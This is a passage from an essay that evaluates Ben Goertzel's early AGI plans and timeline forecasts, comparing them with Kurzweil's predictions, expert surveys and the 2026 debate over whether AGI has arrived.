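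Crowds can also teach an AI bad behavior. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Millions of parrots sharing a knowledge base would have spread such lessons quickly.

### What became of the virtual animals

In September 2007, Novamente announced a partnership with the Electric Sheep Company, which worked in virtual worlds. At a conference the following March, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues presented a method for teaching virtual animals in Second Life (*An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*, 2008). These animals had no language and fell far short of the talking parrots.

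In 2008 the company released part of its software as OpenCog, a free toolkit for AGI research. updategamers' *OpenCog* lists controlling characters in virtual worlds among its first experiments. Goertzel was still showing a Second Life dog at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where two Brazilian programmers played with it through avatars. The blogger covering the talk for The New Atlantis (2009) was unimpressed, and thought Goertzel spent too long on ambiguity in language, an elementary problem that AI researchers had failed to solve for decades. Goertzel ended the talk by asking for money and C++ programmers. OpenCog later supplied software for Hanson Robotics' robots, but neither it nor Novamente produced a population of virtual animals that learned to talk.

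Other researchers took up the broader idea. *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) described learning by interaction in simulated worlds as an established strategy. In 2025 Google DeepMind built SIMA 2, an agent that follows people's instructions inside 3D video games. Its ability with language came from Gemini, a model trained largely on text and other recorded data, and the virtual body came later. Goertzel had planned the reverse order. In a June 2007 blog post, he wrote that Novamente would begin with perceptual and social data from virtual worlds and add Wikipedia and other text later.

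### Learning language without a body

Goertzel illustrated the need for embodiment with two questions for Google. The first is how tall a giraffe is, and a search engine can find a page with the answer. The second is how tall a giraffe is after a steamroller has flattened it. Probably nobody had written that down, so answering it requires knowing what steamrollers do to bodies. Goertzel thought an AI would gain this sort of knowledge from acting in a world.

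Large language models of 2026 answer both questions easily, although most of what they learned about steamrollers came from text. In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Predicting well across millions of stories, manuals and arguments requires information about how things behave, including what heavy rollers do to them. Developers then ask people to compare or rate the model's answers, and adjust it to give more of the kind they prefer.

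Like the parrots, language models learn from a crowd and from human rewards, and everyone who uses a given model draws on the same store of learning. Goertzel was right on all three points. But most of the teaching came from text that people had already written for each other, so nobody needed to build a three-dimensional internet or persuade millions of users to talk to parrots. Developers could also choose the text before training began, which gives language models more protection against bad teachers than Tay had.

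The success of language models counts strongly against the claim that an AI needs a body to learn to use language well, but it doesn't prove that bodies are useless. The people who wrote the models' training text had bodies, and their writing includes much of what they learned from using them. A robot that has to judge how hard to grip an egg may still learn more from practice than from reading.

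### Google's code and data

Six months before the review appeared, Goertzel's *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* considered and rejected a very different way of building AI. He had just given a talk at Google, where Peter Norvig, the director of research, introduced him with a joke. Norvig said he had scheduled human-level intelligence for 2030 in the company's planning software after co-founder Larry Page asked about strong AI, and that within an hour someone had scheduled a Macintosh version for 90 days later.

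Goertzel was convinced that Google had no serious AGI project, and he doubted that it could succeed with one without changing its culture. He regarded AGI as a conceptual problem that Google's excellent programmers and huge amounts of data would not solve. A friend predicted that the company would make clever algorithms with a lot of raw data behind them, "interesting, but far from AGI". Goertzel himself predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it instead of building it.

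The forecast came partly true. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose stated aim was AGI and whose founders included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel. But in 2017 Google's own researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The transformer was a new idea, so Goertzel had some reason to say that code and data weren't enough. It was a way to process sequences efficiently, though, and didn't come from the theory of cognition he thought essential. Most later progress came from training bigger models on more data with more computing power, and from further engineering. Goertzel badly underestimated how far that approach could go.

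### Slow broadening, at speed

Of Goertzel's three families, the first looks most like what happened. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, a typical narrow task. Over the next nine years, developers extended the same basic design to conversation, programming, mathematics and the control of other software. AI gradually became more general, as in the first family, but over years instead of centuries.

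The fit isn't perfect, because Goertzel's first family starts from narrow AI, whereas DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general systems. Slow broadening could also lead into the third family, since AI is already speeding up the development of better AI at some companies. People also disagree about how general current systems are. Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google later argued that AGI had already arrived. Jina AI's *artificial general intelligence is cursed and science fiction isnt helping* calls their definition unclear and interprets it to mean that a general system can do more than one kind of thing, including things its designers did not intend, and takes its tasks from a user's instructions. Goertzel's definition also requires a system to transfer knowledge between domains, which is harder to check in a model whose training text already covers nearly every domain.

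Goertzel's "centuries" would have been a reasonable guess if every new ability had needed its own program. A chess program's code doesn't help anyone write translation software, so a company that wanted both in 2007 had to pay to develop each one. Training on text made it possible to add abilities without writing a program for each, because a model that learns to predict all kinds of writing picks up many abilities in one process.

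## Dates and probabilities, and how they have held up

Goertzel's main complaint about *The Singularity Is Near* is that Kurzweil predicts single years without giving a confidence interval, a range of dates with a stated probability of containing the right one. A reader can't tell from "2029" how surprised Kurzweil would be if human-level AI arrived in 2040. In making this complaint, Goertzel gives 2045 as the date for human-level AI. That is Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, and elsewhere in the manuscript Goertzel gives 2029 for human-level AI. The complaint applies equally to both years.

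In 2007, Goertzel thought human-level AI was plausible by 2015 or 2020, and he didn't consider the chance negligible even by 2010. He also allowed that it might not come until after 2100.

### What such a spread implies

Goertzel put no numbers on these statements, so the figures here are only illustrative. If the date follows a normal distribution centred on 2045, with a 5 percent chance of falling after 2100, the standard deviation is about 33 years. This is because 5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and 55 / 1.645 is about 33. Because the curve is symmetrical, it also puts about 15 percent of the probability before 2010. Most of that falls before 2008, in years already known to have passed without such a machine.

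A narrower curve fixes this but gives too little probability to late dates. If 5 percent of the probability lies before 2020, the standard deviation is about 15 years, and the chance of a date after 2100 falls to roughly 1 in 7,000.

Goertzel's spread therefore needs a skewed distribution that starts in 2007, rises fairly quickly and has a long tail. A simple way to build one is to apply the bell curve to the logarithm of the waiting time. The wait is then as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it.

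| Distribution | Before 2010 | Before 2020 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, centre 2045, standard deviation 33 years | 15% | 23% | 5% |
| Symmetrical, centre 2045, standard deviation 15 years | 1% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Skewed, median 2045 | under 0.001% | 2% | 5% |
| Skewed, median 2030 | 1% | 25% | 5% |

The skewed curve with a median of 2030 comes closest to what Goertzel wrote. Other skewed curves would give somewhat different figures, but it is hard to treat 2045 as the middle of the range if both 2010 and 2100 are serious possibilities. Goertzel was less certain than Kurzweil but seems to have been just as hopeful about human-level AI.

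### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

Goertzel later helped to collect other people's estimates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on AGI held in Washington in March 2009. According to an earlier magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven respondents worked or studied in universities, six of them as doctoral students, and all but four said they were doing AI research. Respondents estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, do as well as a third-grade pupil, produce science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpass people altogether. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent confident it would be reached.

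According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers for the Turing test were a 10 percent chance by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. The dates are skewed in the way Goertzel had described, with 20 years between the first two and 35 between the last two. When AI Impacts surveyed 1,714 AI researchers in 2023 about human-level AI, the corresponding dates were 2027, 2047 and 2186, which is far more skewed.

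People who attend a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most of their colleagues do. In a 2006 poll at an academic AI conference, 41 percent of respondents said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said they never would.

The AGI-09 group agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, but disagreed about the order of those three. One participant thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its mental superiority. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. These disagreements are a problem for any single date for human-level AI, since the abilities that term covers could arrive decades apart.

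### Ten years, if people really tried

Goertzel's public talks were more hopeful than his article. One in 2006, called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", pointed to 2016. Early the next year, he gave a separate date for each route to AGI. He guessed that copying the brain's methods would take until around 2040. He thought computer science could produce powerful AGI by 2020 if funders made a concerted effort, and that Novamente could do it in five years if it had enough money and everything went right. By his estimate, the company had built about 40 percent of its system. He joked that 2020 had a nice ring to it, and did not present it as a careful calculation. He had just told the audience that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that even Microsoft couldn't say how long the next version of Windows would take.

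At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel said he had seven years left, which still meant 2016. The blogger for The New Atlantis noted that his earlier forecast of ten years had applied only "if we really tried". Goertzel's 2021 CV lists a 2014 book of essays still called *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*.

None of these dates held, but the condition makes it hard to call them wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh call such statements plans, which they define as predictions that people will reach a goal if they carry out certain steps. If nobody carries out the steps, the prediction remains untested, and the missed date doesn't show whether people could have reached the goal on time.

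Goertzel also never said how much effort counted as really trying. In an undated interview by Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said "the species certainly didn't" try. In his view, the people who controlled the money started trying only after ChatGPT had impressed them. If his ten years began then, in late 2022, they would end in late 2032. Because the start date can move in this way, the forecast is very difficult to refute.

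Webmind, where Goertzel was chief technology officer from 1997 to 2001, provides some indirect evidence about whether money would have been enough. According to his CV, the company raised $21 million and employed more than 80 scientists and engineers. It didn't produce AGI, but it also had to build commercial products, such as a system for predicting markets, so it wasn't a pure test either.

Most of the researchers surveyed at AGI-09 doubted that money mattered much. When asked to imagine AGI research receiving $100 billion a year (or $1 billion in some copies, because of a typing error), they moved their dates by only a few years. Some thought a few capable researchers had to make theoretical breakthroughs first. Others expected heavy funding to turn scientists into administrators, or pointed to Japan's well-funded Fifth Generation computer project, which had failed. If they were right,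 Goertzel's condition made little difference and his dates were too early.

Later events suggest that money matters more than they thought, because language models improved as companies spent heavily on computing. But the same money would have bought far less computing in 2006. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumed, a training run that cost $10 million in 2022 would have cost about $650 billion then. No plausible research budget could have paid for the approach that eventually worked. Goertzel's own design might have needed less computing, but nobody funded it on the scale he wanted.

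Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI by 2029. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already included investors' habit of putting large sums into a technology only after it has proved itself. This is an advantage of extrapolating a trend, because Kurzweil's forecast doesn't depend on anyone taking his advice, so people can check it in 2029.

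Goertzel's later forecasts are also easier to check. In March 2024 he said human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030 but could come as early as 2027, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* (2024). In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable and gave 2027–28 as his best guess. He told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate and that 2027 or 2032 would be close to it.

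Goertzel's range had shrunk from about ninety years to about five and was now centred on Kurzweil's date. He now called Kurzweil "remarkably accurate". But the two forecasts are not independent, because in 2024 Goertzel cited Kurzweil's modelling as one of three reasons for his dates. The other two were the improvement of language models and his work on Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog. The two men still disagree about what follows human-level AI. Kurzweil expects the Singularity 16 years later, while Goertzel expects AI well above human level within six to twelve months.

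### Kurzweil's earlier predictions

Kurzweil had also made forecasts that came due sooner. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail, and Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge the results. They split the description into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgments in all:

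| Judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

That makes 42 percent correct, which Armstrong and colleagues found impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would combine the idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Such detailed predictions are easy to get wrong. Someone who predicted only that computers would get faster would have scored better, but the forecast would have been less informative.

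Kurzweil's opinion of his own record was much higher. Reviews he commissioned found him right on 102 of 108 predictions (94 percent) in one count and 127 of 147 (86 percent) in another. Some of the difference may come from how each reviewer divided and interpreted the text, but a gap of more than 40 points is hard to explain that way. The gap supports Goertzel's complaint about the missing confidence intervals. A forecaster who believes about nine in ten of his predictions came true, when independent judges found that about four in ten did, will probably state the next ones too confidently.

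Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should trust Kurzweil's trends in computing more than his judgment. They tested the trends by considering how history might have gone differently. A worse Black Death in Europe could have delayed the industrial revolution by centuries, so they rejected the claim that a law of accelerating returns fixes the pace of all history. But it is hard to imagine a modern technological civilization in which computing would not have grown exponentially, and the growth had already continued through several changes of hardware. This reasoning supports only the hardware part of the 2029 forecast.

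### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." If they are right, AGI arrived three years before the date Kurzweil predicted.

The AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, responded that month with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Goertzel's 2021 CV lists him as the society's chairman, and Shapira introduces him as its leader. The response points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It then compares the model's results with the many tests researchers have proposed.

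The most relevant result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a program has to work out the goal without instructions. This is a closer test of the knowledge transfer required by Goertzel's definition than an exam on familiar subjects. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. The test's makers warn that a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI. Astra scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, another benchmark in OpenAI's own results.

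The society also asked which system people were talking about. Days after the two statements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, which Astra then formalized and checked. The proof is therefore good evidence of what AI can do, but weaker evidence that Astra is AGI. Goertzel is not a neutral judge either, because he thinks language models alone will not become AGI, and his own project combines them with other methods.

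Some forecasts cannot be scored because their terms have no agreed definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticizes the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, for predicting simply "AGI 2027", with no definition that would let anyone score it at the end of that year. The previous edition had set a threshold for shopping by AI agents of 5 percent of large retailers' online sales. Agents did start buying things, but their purchases fell short of that share, so the publishers could mark the prediction wrong.

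The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a strict definition that required a commercial system to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that surpassed nearly every lawyer and programmer would still not qualify if it couldn't do most of a sales manager's job.

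The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and 2029 looks much too early on this definition.

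People closer to the technology expect AGI far sooner. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that in October 2026 the DeepMind founder expected AGI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The largest single reason was METR's finding of faster research at Anthropic. Their forecast for AI researchers that outperform the best human teams assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause by companies or governments would leave it untested, like Goertzel's forecast for 2016.

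Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

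The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, by Todd's account. Goertzel was much closer, since his predictions for 2026 included contributions to long-standing open problems and possibly progress on the Millennium problems.

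The panel's date of 2050 is therefore probably too late, especially since its members answered in April and May, before Astra came out. But Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. The panel's definition is about doing people's jobs, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence about that than about raw ability.
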